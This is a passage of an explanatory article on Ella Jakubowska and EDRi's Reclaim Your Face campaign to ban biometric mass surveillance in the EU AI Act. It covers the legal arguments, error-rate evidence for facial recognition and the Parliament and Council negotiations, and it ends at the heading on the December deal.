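# Ella Jakubowska's campaign against biometric mass surveillance in the EU AI Act

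## Who is Ella Jakubowska, and what did her campaign ask for?

Ella Jakubowska is a digital rights campaigner and head of policy at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of more than 40 non-governmental organisations. She was a leading voice of Reclaim Your Face, a campaign that asked the European Union to ban biometric mass surveillance. Biometric data come from a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of walking, and can single that person out. The campaign uses the term "biometric mass surveillance" for the use of such data to watch people in public without a specific target, or with arbitrarily chosen targets. The campaign began in 2020, some months before the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act was drafted. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and it bans only part of what she wanted banned.

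Before joining EDRi, Ella Jakubowska worked in digital business transformation, and her master's degree in human rights included research on feminist approaches to science and technology, according to an early profile, Access Now's *Ella Jakubowska*. In 2020 she was EDRi's policy and campaigns officer, working on biometric technologies, and by July 2021 she was a policy advisor. A later profile, Tech Policy Press' *Ella Jakubowska*, lists her as head of policy, in charge of the network's strategic advocacy, and mentions her place on Politico's 2021 list of the 28 most influential people in European tech. She has also fought the EU's draft regulation on child sexual abuse material, under which private messages would be scanned. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi*, she described it as among the most "dangerous and misguided" proposals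 she had ever seen. She also said in the interview that a ban on biometric surveillance had been her priority since she joined EDRi, and recalled that many people had told the network it was asking for the impossible.

The AI Act is an EU law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and bans a short list of uses. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes such laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, then amend and adopt them. The three institutions usually settle the final wording in closed negotiations called trilogues.

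### From a face to an alert

Facial recognition software finds a face in a camera's picture and turns it into a template, a string of numbers that is nearly the same for two photos of one person but different for two people. It then compares the template with those on a watchlist, such as a list of wanted suspects, and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score passes the operator's chosen threshold, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person.

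Lowering the threshold catches more of the people on the police's list but also flags more strangers. Even a system that wrongly flagged only one passer-by in a thousand would raise 100 false alerts a day in a station with 100,000 daily passengers.

Unlocking a phone uses similar software, but only to check whether one face matches one template, which the owner stored. To identify people on a list, software running on a street camera must make a template of everyone in view. The AI Act calls this remote biometric identification. It is "real-time" when the software runs on a live feed and retrospective ("post" in the Act) when it runs later on recorded footage, which can be years old and come from an ordinary security camera.

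Two related techniques can work without identifying anyone. Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups, such as by sex or supposed ethnicity, and emotion recognition is said to infer feelings or intentions from a face, voice or body. EDRi wanted all of these covered when they are used to watch the general public.

### The demands of May 2020

EU law already restricted the use of biometric data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids processing such data to identify people, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The Law Enforcement Directive, its counterpart for the police, permits this processing only when strictly necessary and with safeguards. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI that proposed to treat remote biometric identification as "high risk" and to require checks on such systems. Weiss (2020) noted that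 the Commission had reportedly dropped an earlier idea for a temporary ban on facial recognition from the final draft.

EDRi published *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* on 13 May 2020, with Jakubowska as lead author and Diego Naranjo, then head of policy, as co-lead. *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (Jakubowska and Naranjo, 2020) called for a permanent stop to all biometric processing in public spaces that has "the effect or potential effect to establish mass surveillance". Three of its six demands called on member states to halt such deployments at once, disclose every existing and planned one, and abandon bills that would make them legal. The other three called mainly on the Commission to stop EU money from reaching such projects, review the EU's existing laws on biometrics, and impose an "immediate and indefinite ban", if necessary by taking member states to court. Europe was in its first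 COVID-19 lockdowns, and Jakubowska drew a comparison with them in a statement that Weiss quoted, saying that biometric mass surveillance would make emergency states of suspicion "a permanent feature of public life".

The campaign's demands covered companies and schools as well as police forces, and "public space" included shopping centres, stadiums, public transport and the internet. The demands applied whether or not the operator intended mass surveillance.

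The proposed ban did not cover unlocking one's own phone. It also left the police free to run a targeted check on a particular person if a clear and public law allowed it, they had reasonable suspicion of a serious crime or threat, and a judge or an independent authority had authorised it. Jakubowska and Naranjo did not count a watchlist camera as targeted, because it scans every passer-by to find the few people on the list. They warned that many uses outside the ban might still be illegal under existing law.

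The boundary of the proposed ban is less firm than the word "ban" suggests. One of the paper's cases is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested automated lie detection for travellers at the EU's borders. The paper concedes that the project did not meet its own criterion of indiscriminately processing the data of passers-by. It still classifies the project as mass surveillance, because it was not aimed at individuals of lawful interest and its subjects were generally marginalised people. This is understandable as a political argument, but a legislator would have had trouble turning it into a statutory definition.

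### The evidence from schools and streets

Jakubowska and Naranjo counted at least 15 European countries that had experimented with biometric technologies in public in ways that lead to mass surveillance. Twelve of the 15 were EU member states, and the others were Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which left the EU in January 2020. The count includes both brief trials and permanent systems, so it shows how widely interest had spread but gives little indication of how many people the cameras watched.

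Jakubowska and Naranjo examined one case at length. In July 2019 the regional authority of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur asked the CNIL, France's data protection authority, to approve facial recognition at the entrance of the Ampère high school in Marseille. The year-long trial would also include a school in Nice, and the region said it would rely on the consent of students and parents. The system was supposed to help guards keep out strangers, spot people using a false identity and get students through the gate faster. The CNIL accepted these aims but rejected facial recognition, since badges would do the same job with far less intrusion. In 2020 the administrative court in Marseille also ruled against the scheme, in a case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net and others. Consent was the weak point, because students can hardly refuse freely when the request comes from the authority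 that runs their school. Jakubowska and Naranjo also cited a Polish school that used biometrics to hand out lunches, where pupils who opted out had to wait until 600 others had eaten.

A regulator and a court stopped the Marseille scheme under existing law, which a sceptic could take as evidence that no new ban was needed. The campaign's reply is in an open letter of April 2021, coordinated by EDRi and reproduced in full in Statewatch's *To protect fundamental rights, a ban on biometric mass surveillance is needed* (2021). The 52 organisations that signed it argued that such victories come one at a time, and only after volunteers have investigated and sued. In Italy, campaigners got a system in Como switched off, but the same use then appeared in Turin. Denmark had passed a law allowing football crowds to be scanned. The Danish example is the stronger of the two, because stricter enforcement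 of existing rules would not obviously have prevented the scanning.

In July 2021 EDRi published "The Rise and Rise of Biometric Mass Surveillance in the EU", a legal analysis of biometric mass surveillance practices in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland (Montag, Mcleod and colleagues, 2021). The six authors were University of Edinburgh students who worked for EDRi through a student-run legal aid initiative and stated openly that they were not lawyers. Jakubowska led the project for EDRi, which also wrote the foreword and the introductions to the country chapters. EDRi's description of the research as independent therefore needs some qualification.

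Cologne is the most detailed German case. Since April 2016, the police there had added 26 fixed cameras around the main station and the cathedral, although crime in the area was already falling. Cameras in the city covered doctors' practices, law firms, places of worship and a square with several LGBT+ venues. In January 2021, the city's administrative court ordered the police to stop filming one of the squares by the station until it reached a final decision, partly because crime there was low. Montag and colleagues describe the cameras as "biometric-ready", meaning they are capable of live facial recognition. EDRi's own summary, *Depths of biometric mass surveillance in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland*, says the authorities deployed facial recognition outside these venues, which the study's account of the cameras does not establish. EDRi could answer that its ban was also meant to cover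 potential surveillance, but that would not support its claim that facial recognition was deployed.

The Hamburg case is better evidence. After the G20 summit there, police used facial recognition to identify people retrospectively in about 17 terabytes of images and video, and the city's data protection authority found that they had no legal basis for doing so.

The Dutch and Polish findings were more varied. In the Netherlands, EDRi's foreword points to a biometric database that held data on foreign nationals simply because they were foreign, and to "Living Labs", city projects that pooled biometric and other data to try to predict, among other things, how aggressive people would become. Poland had few live cameras. EDRi worried instead about the build-up of databases that could later serve such cameras, and about a quarantine app that made people prove by selfie that they were at home.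 Police kept visiting some of them after their quarantine had ended.

### The petition

Reclaim Your Face started in November 2020, and its main tool was a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition with legal effect. If a million EU citizens sign within a year, with a minimum number in each of at least seven member states, the Commission must meet the organisers and reply. It may refuse the request but must explain why. The European Commission (2021) registered the initiative on 7 January 2021. Wahl (2021), in *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance*, points out that registration meant only that the request was legally admissible, and that the Commission had not yet considered its substance.

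The text went further than the 2020 paper, which had focused on how these practices were illegal under existing law. In it, the campaign asked for a new legal act that explicitly prohibited them, arguing that the general rules had broad exceptions and left national governments too much discretion. The ban would apply to public and private bodies and cover trial uses. Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* names Naranjo and Riccardo Coluccini as the official representatives. Jakubowska coordinated the campaign but was not an official representative. The same page lists about €46,800 in funding up to August 2021, all but €2,000 from EDRi.

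Signing opened on 17 February 2021, with 39 organisations in the coalition, according to EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021). The initiative had more than 43,500 signatures by 1 April, but signing then slowed, and the total was 56,000 in early July. The Commission extended the deadline because of the pandemic. When the initiative closed on 1 August 2022, it had around 80,000 signatures, according to *Other Stories* from the EU-run European Citizens' Initiative Forum. That was 8 per cent of the million it needed, and more than half of the signatures had come in the first six weeks.

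Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) explains the shortfall by saying that all six initiatives ever to reach a million signatures had used targeted advertising on social media, which a privacy campaign could not decently do. EU rules also required the organisers to ask each signatory for an identity number, or for a full address and date of birth, which was awkward for a campaign against collecting personal data. Both problems made signatures harder to collect, but they can hardly account for the whole shortfall. Support was also uneven across countries, with almost 30,000 of the signatures coming from Germany.

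So the initiative failed, and the Commission had no duty to answer it. But the coalition had grown to 76 organisations, including football supporters, a trade union federation and advocates for Roma and Sinti. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the coalition now turned to the lawmakers negotiating it.

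## Why does she hold that biometric mass surveillance cannot be made safe?

The coalition entered those negotiations arguing that no safeguards could make biometric mass surveillance acceptable. Jakubowska and Naranjo had made this argument in 2020. Jakubowska (2023) repeated it in *The EU wants to make facial recognition history* that November, when lawmakers were discussing "narrow" exceptions for the police.

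Jakubowska argues that the police cannot look for one person in a public place without scanning everyone there, and that scanning everyone violates the core of the right to privacy, which EU law does not permit for any purpose. In her view, greater accuracy would not solve this, because a perfect system would track people even better. She also argues that cameras installed for a narrow purpose are later used for wider ones, and that software can do the same tracking on recorded footage long after the event.

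### What counts as targeted

Jakubowska pointed out in 2023 that live facial recognition cameras scan everyone in view, even when the police are looking only for people suspected of serious crimes. Supporters of the technology accept this, but disagree with her about whether such a search is targeted.

Jakubowska and Naranjo judge whether surveillance is targeted by asking whether the police suspected a person before they began to watch. They take this test from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which says that untargeted surveillance "starts without prior suspicion". They also point to the Law Enforcement Directive, which distinguishes people whom the police have serious grounds to suspect from everyone else. A police force can say that its facial recognition is targeted because the cameras look for particular people and ignore the rest. London's Metropolitan Police immediately and permanently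 deletes the biometric data of anyone who is not on its list, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). On Jakubowska and Naranjo's view, quick deletion makes no difference, because the software has already processed the person's face.

The test is coherent but broad. A camera that checks every number plate against a list of stolen cars would also fail it, so the lack of prior suspicion cannot be the whole objection. Jakubowska and Naranjo also argue that a face is part of a person's identity and, unlike a number plate, is very hard to change.

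### The essence of a right

Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a limit on a right only if the limit has a basis in law, respects the "essence" of the right, and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Proportionality involves weighing the intrusion against the aim, so a serious enough crime and good enough safeguards can justify an intrusion. But a measure that violates the essence of a right is unlawful no matter how serious the crime is or how carefully the police act.

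Jakubowska wrote in 2023, "You cannot safeguard the violation of a fundamental human right." Much of her case depends on whether scanning a crowd violates the essence of privacy. If it does, her conclusion follows, but if scanning is only a serious intrusion, a court would examine the safeguards.

Jakubowska and Naranjo rely mainly on the first Schrems judgment (2015), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that laws giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromise the essence of privacy. They conclude that constant, indiscriminate biometric surveillance must compromise it too. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the court had reached a different result in Digital Rights Ireland (2014), which concerned a directive requiring companies to store data about everyone's calls and messages. The court found the essence of privacy unaffected because the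 companies kept only metadata, such as who had contacted whom, and not the contents. It still struck the directive down as disproportionate.

Neither judgment was about faces, so applying them to cameras relies on an analogy that can be argued either way. A record that someone passed a corner at 9.15 looks more like metadata than like the text of a letter. But EU law gives biometric data special protection, and a list of the people who entered a clinic or joined a march can reveal a good deal about their health or politics. The analogy is also stronger for some systems than for others. Jakubowska and Naranjo write of "constant, real-time surveillance", which describes a permanent citywide network better than a police van parked in a shopping street for an afternoon.

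Their second argument is based on human dignity, which the Charter calls inviolable. In their view, biometric surveillance turns people's own bodies against them. They quote the Fundamental Rights Agency in support, but the agency is more cautious, saying that the effect on people's lives "may be so significant" as to affect their dignity.

The proportionality argument is stronger, as Digital Rights Ireland shows. But it normally requires evidence about a particular use, the crime in question and the alternatives. This makes it harder to justify the ban Jakubowska and Naranjo wanted, which would apply "regardless of any arguments for any specific deployment".

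### What the Strasbourg court decided

The closest judgment on facial recognition itself is *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), from the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin protested alone on the Moscow underground with a cardboard figure of an activist. Police found pictures of the protest on the messaging service Telegram, identified him in less than two days, and arrested him on the underground several days later. A Russian court convicted him of failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration.

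The police had kept no record of using facial recognition, but the Strasbourg judges inferred that they had used it on both the Telegram pictures and live cameras, because nobody had offered another explanation for how quickly they had identified Glukhin. The judges held unanimously that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression. They called the technology "highly intrusive" and required "the highest level of justification" for live use.

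This strongly supports Jakubowska's view of how serious the intrusion is, but it is much weaker support for a ban. The European Court of Human Rights expressly declined to consider whether facial recognition "may in general be regarded as justified under the Convention". It also asked for detailed rules and strong safeguards, particularly for live cameras, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safeguards are irrelevant. The judgment quotes a statement by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, that remote biometric identification in public "entails mass surveillance". However, the quotation appears in the judgment's survey of background material, and the Court does not adopt it.

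Cocito (2024) notes that the judges in *Glukhin v. Russia* never asked whether facial recognition violates the essence of the right to private life, and suggests that their silence may even count against a ban based on fundamental rights. That reads too much into their silence, since the court said it was leaving the general question aside.

### Serbia's cameras and the case of Mr H

Jakubowska's argument that narrow uses will grow wider is a prediction about politics, and she supports it with the example of Serbia. She wrote that the Serbian government had twice used the exceptions in the Commission's draft AI Act to try to legalise thousands of Huawei facial recognition cameras.

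Both attempts failed. The interior minister withdrew the first draft law on 23 September 2021, according to EDRi's *Serbia withdraws a proposed Biometric Surveillance Bill following national and international pressure*. The government withdrew the second on 26 December 2022, after a public consultation described in the SHARE Foundation's *Round two of the battle against mass biometric surveillance*.

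The role of the AI Act is less clear. The SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group in Belgrade, had already been fighting the cameras for two and a half years when the first draft was defeated, so the project was older than the Commission's proposal of April 2021. The Act's exceptions may have given the ministry a respectable model to copy, but Jakubowska's article does not explain how the drafts drew on them. Serbia is better evidence for the simpler point SHARE's Andrej Petrovski made to RFE/RL, that the authorities "first bought the equipment and then tried to legalize it". Defeating the drafts did not remove the equipment. Biometric Update's *Serbia’s surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit* reports that the network had grown to 8,000 cameras by 2024, although biometric surveillance was still not legal in Serbia.

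Recorded footage raises the same worry about infrastructure, since ordinary security cameras already supply the pictures. The Commission argued that retrospective identification is less harmful because the police have time to check the result. Jakubowska, Maryam and Mahmoudi (2023) replied in *Retrospective facial recognition surveillance conceals human rights abuses in plain sight* that extra time does not restore anonymity, and that it also lets the authorities look back, weeks or months later, at who attended a protest or spoke to a journalist.

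Their main example is a man they call Mr H. After a burglary at a French logistics company in 2019, police compared security footage with a government database of 8 million facial images. The software listed 200 possible suspects, and the police picked out Mr H and charged him. The court refused his lawyer's request to know how the software had produced the list and sentenced him to 18 months in prison, although, by their account, no physical evidence connected him to the crime. *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Law Enforcement in France* (Lelieur, 2024) cites a Lyon criminal court judgment of 31 October 2019, probably from the same case.

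The case is troubling, but mostly as a matter of evidence and fair trial. The police were investigating a particular crime and had pictures of the people who committed it, which is close to the targeted check that the 2020 paper would have allowed. Glukhin's case better illustrates what Jakubowska fears, because there the police identified a peaceful protester.

The French database's later history supports her more strongly, because police officers evidently did not treat its strict limits on facial recognition as strict. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the facial recognition rules in April 2022. Gindre (2024) explains that they permit a search only in cases of "absolute necessity", when there is doubt about a person's identity. But officers had been able to run facial matching on their work phones since that January. In 2023 the police's own inspectorate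 reported that officers used the database "very frequently" for identity checks in the street, according to Biometric Update's *French police use of real time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*. Queries rose from 375,000 in 2019 to nearly a million in 2024, and nobody can say how many of them were unlawful.

### Gikay's case for regulation

In *Policing Facial Recognition*, Gikay (2025), a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, argues that a ban is unrealistic and that the risks are manageable, drawing on the British police's long experience with live facial recognition. Campaigners once objected to cameras on London buses and to automatic passport gates, but the public now accepts both. Gikay expects the public to accept facial recognition too, and argues that lawmakers should focus on deciding when its use is proportionate.

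The history shows that people can get used to surveillance, but not whether they were right to. Jakubowska would agree that they can, since she and Naranjo list "normalisation" among the dangers.

Gikay's stronger point concerns the "chilling effect", the tendency of people to avoid lawful activities when they think someone is watching. Jakubowska wrote that research had "proven" this effect to be severe. Gikay answers that it depends on the setting. The Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, and an estimated two million people came. Attendance figures cannot show who stayed away, but they make a large effect at street festivals hard to believe. Gikay accepts that the concern is real at political protests, and possibly where the police already watch minority communities too closely. The police first used live facial recognition at a protest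 in May 2026, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026).

Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, adds that bans prevent governments from gathering the evidence they need to write good rules. Gikay instead proposes fairly demanding rules that would prohibit facial recognition for some categories of offence, require stronger justification for more intrusive uses, and make the police obtain independent authorisation for some deployments.

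### How often the London cameras are wrong

In 2020 Jakubowska and Naranjo wrote that pilot projects were showing "extremely high error rates". That was a fair description at the time. Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) examined six trials that ran from June 2018 to February 2019. The software flagged 42 people and was right about eight of them, or 19 per cent. Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition* reported that the police calculated an error rate of about one in 1,000. The police figure is so much lower because it counts errors as a share of all the faces scanned, not just of the people flagged.

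The 19 per cent figure should no longer be used to describe the technology. Between September 2024 and September 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and recorded ten false alerts. Officers stopped six of the ten people, each for less than five minutes, and arrested none of them. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at least 99 per cent of alerts were correct. Jakubowska was still calling public facial recognition "notoriously unreliable" in late 2023, a charge that the London figures now make hard to sustain.

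Bias is more difficult to assess. Gikay relies on a 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, which the Metropolitan Police had commissioned. The testers placed 400 volunteers in a crowd of about 130,000 people and counted false matches at different thresholds. Gikay gives these results:

| Match threshold | False matches, Black volunteers | False matches, White volunteers |
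|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The Metropolitan Police uses a threshold of 0.64, and Gikay concludes that the system works at that threshold without significant ethnic bias. In a passage Gikay quotes from their book, Fussey and Murray object that the test could not have found bias at that setting because it produced no false matches. Gikay replies that the disparity fell steadily as the threshold rose.

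The table shows that a higher threshold reduces false matches for everyone, including Black people. It does not show that the few remaining errors fall evenly, and 400 volunteers are too few to reveal how a very rare error is distributed among millions of passers-by. The street data give some reason for concern. Of the people wrongly flagged in the force's 2025 figures, 80 per cent were Black, according to Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* (2025). That is eight people out of ten, a very small sample, and interpreting it would also require knowing the ethnic make-up of the crowds that the cameras scanned.

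### One suspect among 100,000 people

Suppose that 100,000 people each walk through a station once and that one of them is on the police's watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports test results for a system that some police forces could use. At a threshold used in real deployments, the system recognised 89 per cent of the people on its watchlist. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, and about one in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800.

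| Watchlist | Faces scanned | Chance of finding the suspect | False alerts expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 faces | 100,000 | 89% | about 18 |
| 1,800 faces | 100,000 | 89% | about 2 |

Only about one alert in 20 would be for the suspect with the longer list, and about one in three with the shorter one. These are rough estimates, because the laboratory scaled them down from a test with 180,000 faces in which only three volunteers set off a false alert. At the rate the Metropolitan Police recorded in 2024–25, the same crowd would produce a false alert only about once every three days.

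Evidence of this kind can settle arguments about error. It supports keeping watchlists short and thresholds high, and it backs Gikay's claim that the police can reduce mistakes to a low level. It doesn't change the second column, because the software scans 100,000 faces to find one person whether it makes eighteen mistakes or none. Someone who thinks a scan followed by instant deletion does no harm will see two people inconvenienced and a suspect probably caught. Jakubowska sees 99,999 people put through a police line-up without cause. She and Naranjo wrote of such surveillance that "if it is 100% accurate, it can be even worse", because the authorities could then single out activists or minorities without fail.

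The figures do show how many faces police scan for each arrest. In London, the rate was about 3,100 faces per arrest in 2024–25. Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, according to Statewatch, or about 18,800 faces per arrest. A court that accepted some scanning in principle could still find one of these rates proportionate and the other not.

An English court had an opportunity to consider this in April 2026, in a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy. Officers had stopped, questioned and detained one claimant, Shaun Thompson, in 2024 after the software confused him with his brother. The other claimant, Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, said she now avoided protests where the cameras were in use. The court accepted that the cameras interfere with people's rights, but held that the policy was clear enough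 about whom the police may look for and where. The claimants had argued their case narrowly, as a commentary on the legal blog Inforrm explains, so the judges did not decide whether the scanning was necessary or discriminatory. They also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those the police had begun to use in Croydon, south London. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

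## How did the proposed ban fare in the AI Act negotiations?

The EU set out to settle the matter in advance by statute, whereas the English judges had reviewed one police force's policy after the cameras were in use. On 21 April 2021 the Commission published its draft of the AI Act, which would ban the police from using live facial recognition in public places except to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or locate suspects in serious crimes. The exceptions would apply only in countries that passed a law to adopt them, and the police would need authorisation for each use.

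### The Commission's draft

The draft did not ban live identification by companies, or by public bodies other than the police. It also left the police free to search recorded footage. EDRi's *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* (2021) illustrated that gap with Clearview AI, an American company that built a huge database of faces from online photos and lets police forces search it. The draft also left emotion recognition and biometric categorisation legal.

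EDRi still called the draft "a small but significant step in the right direction". Sarah Chander, who led the network's work on AI, explained why in an opinion piece, *EU's new artificial intelligence law risks enabling Orwellian surveillance states* (Chander, 2021). The Commission had accepted that some uses of AI are too harmful to allow, which she said was a stronger position than many had expected. But she found the bans themselves "relatively feeble". She thought the exceptions left plenty of room for mass surveillance, although Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, had announced the draft by saying there was "no room for mass surveillance in our society".

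Jakubowska was harsher when she looked back two years later. In EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), she called the draft a blueprint for using the technology and wrote that it would have allowed cameras "on every street" to look for people smuggling exotic plants. The plant example has a real basis, because the Commission took its list of serious crimes from the European arrest warrant, which covers 32 types of offence, including trafficking in endangered plant species. "On every street" is more of an exaggeration, because each use would have needed authorisation. Jakubowska answered that the police routinely cite terrorism and missing children to justify near-permanent surveillance, a point she took from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions.

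### Pressure for a wider ban

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had asked for a moratorium on remote biometric identification in public. *EDPS Comments on Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal* (Pingen, 2021) reported that, two days after the draft appeared, he regretted that the Commission had not followed his advice. In June 2021 he and the European Data Protection Board went further and called for a general ban on using AI to recognise human features automatically in public spaces, "in any context", including faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voices and keystrokes (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). The EU's own privacy regulators were therefore asking for at least as much as the campaign on this point.

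On 30 November 2021, civil society groups published a joint position on the whole AI Act, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). EDRi drafted it with nine other organisations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Disability Forum. The text gives the number of signatories as 114, while EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) gives it as 120. The signatories included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a union of app drivers and couriers, and groups working with Roma people, migrants and sex workers.

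The signatories wanted the ban on remote biometric identification to apply to all users, not only the police, and to recorded footage as well as live feeds. They also wanted to remove the exceptions and stop companies from selling systems that buyers could foreseeably use in prohibited ways. They asked for further bans on emotion recognition, on categorising people in public spaces, on categorising them by protected characteristics anywhere, and on "AI physiognomy", meaning software that claims to read a person's character or beliefs from their body. According to Statewatch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*, Statewatch had revealed the day before that interior ministries, by contrast, wanted private companies to be able to run identification systems on behalf of the police.

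In May 2022, EDRi and 52 other organisations wrote to members of the European Parliament (MEPs) with a shorter list of demands. Biometric Update's *Privacy advocates urge EU to prohibit 'biometric mass surveillance' with AI Act* describes three proposed amendments to a single clause, which would apply the ban to private as well as public bodies, extend it to retrospective identification, and remove the exceptions.

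The Council settled its position on 18 November 2022. It exempted AI systems used for the military, defence or national security from the whole law, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. Jakubowska wrote that the Council had also widened the Commission's exceptions for facial recognition and weakened the safeguards. She noted that Austria and Germany had openly disagreed with such wide use.

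### The Parliament's vote of June 2023

The Parliament went almost as far as the campaign had asked. In spring 2023, negotiators from all seven political groups agreed on a text that banned live biometric identification in public outright, for companies as well as the police. It also banned retrospective identification, except when the police were prosecuting a serious crime and had a judge's authorisation (Pingen, 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*). The text prohibited categorisation by sensitive characteristics such as gender, ethnicity or political views; emotion recognition by the police, border authorities, employers and schools; and the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build databases.

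The exception for retrospective identification was a concession to the European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's centre-right group, which had failed to get exceptions for live use through the committees. Before the full Parliament voted, the EPP again proposed exceptions for live use, to find missing people and criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant, and to prevent terrorist attacks. The group argued that in extraordinary circumstances the risks could be "outweighed by the substantial benefits", above all to children's safety.

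On 14 June 2023, MEPs kept the full ban by 335 votes to 235 (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*). They rejected the EPP's statement about benefits by 327 to 233, then passed the whole text by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of the two MEPs steering the law, said of the EPP's manoeuvre, "It's better to respect pacts. Otherwise, you lose face." The other, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, defended the text on security grounds, since the police could still use the technology after a serious crime if a court agreed. Jakubowska described the result as "neither a knife-edge, nor a landslide"; by her count, the closest biometric vote passed by 38.

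Jakubowska called the vote the campaign's biggest achievement to date, but she had two complaints. She saw no reason to treat recorded footage more leniently than live video, and she found it incoherent to ban emotion recognition as pseudoscience in some places and allow it in others. The second complaint is only partly convincing. If the software cannot read emotions, it will fail everywhere, but a wrong guess about a shopper does less harm than one about a suspect or an asylum seeker.

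In Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023), Jakubowska and Chander identified other gaps. The Parliament had not banned AI that profiles migrants in a discriminatory way or helps with pushbacks, in which border guards illegally force people back across a frontier. It had also refused to let public-interest organisations file complaints about systems that break the law. Jakubowska pointed out that the Act covered only AI, so it largely left alone the biometric databases that AI systems search.

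One further amendment, which would have banned automated surveillance of people's behaviour in public, failed narrowly. *Historic vote* (2023), a statement by Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party MEP who supported the amendment, gives the result as 277 in favour, 306 against and 38 abstentions. France had just passed a law permitting this kind of surveillance.

### The Olympic cameras

On 23 March 2023, the French National Assembly approved algorithmic video surveillance for the 2024 Paris Olympics. Foroudi (2023) reported in *France looks to AI-powered surveillance to secure Olympics* that the software analyses security camera footage and alerts an operator when it detects what the government called "pre-determined events", such as a crowd surge. The law ruled out facial recognition, and the government denied that the system would use any biometrics, according to The Record. France's constitutional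 court accepted the scheme that May.

Jakubowska did not accept that description and called the practice behavioural profiling. In her article that November, she cited the law as proof of France's "aspirations for biometric mass surveillance". Civil society groups made the argument more fully in an open letter published by Human Rights Watch (2023). EU law counts data about a person's behaviour as biometric if they allow someone to identify that person uniquely. The groups argued that software cannot spot suspicious behaviour without analysing how individuals move and separating each from the crowd, and that this amounts to identification.

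That stretches the definition. A program can detect that someone has fallen over without being able to identify them, so the government had the better argument on this narrow point. The worry about precedent is stronger. France was the first EU country to give such surveillance a legal basis, according to Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother is Watching the Olympic Games* (2023), and its government had already tried and failed to do so in two earlier laws unrelated to the Olympics. The Games therefore look more like an opportunity to legalise the surveillance than the reason for doing so.

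### What the governments wanted

Trilogues began on the evening of the June vote. Most of what the governments said there stayed private until *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) drew on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. France's main concern was national security. Its representative had told the other ambassadors in November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", and at least eight other countries later backed this position.

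In a paper of 24 November 2023, France also asked for an exception to allow searches for people by a badge or accessory that expressed a political opinion or religious belief, when those people were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. At a meeting that month, France, Italy, Hungary and four other states asked for a longer list of crimes that would justify live facial recognition. Greece wanted prisons and border areas left out of any ban.

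The best case for exceptions is an emergency, such as a child abducted an hour ago in a city full of cameras. A full ban would forbid the police to use facial recognition even then. Jakubowska doubted that it would help in such cases, and complained that the industry cited national security to avoid producing evidence that the technology worked. Her complaint was fair, because the governments were asking for a permanent power and it was up to them to show its value. She also predicted that exceptions would lead to many new surveillance laws, which campaigners would have to fight in all 27 member states.

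### The deal of 8 December

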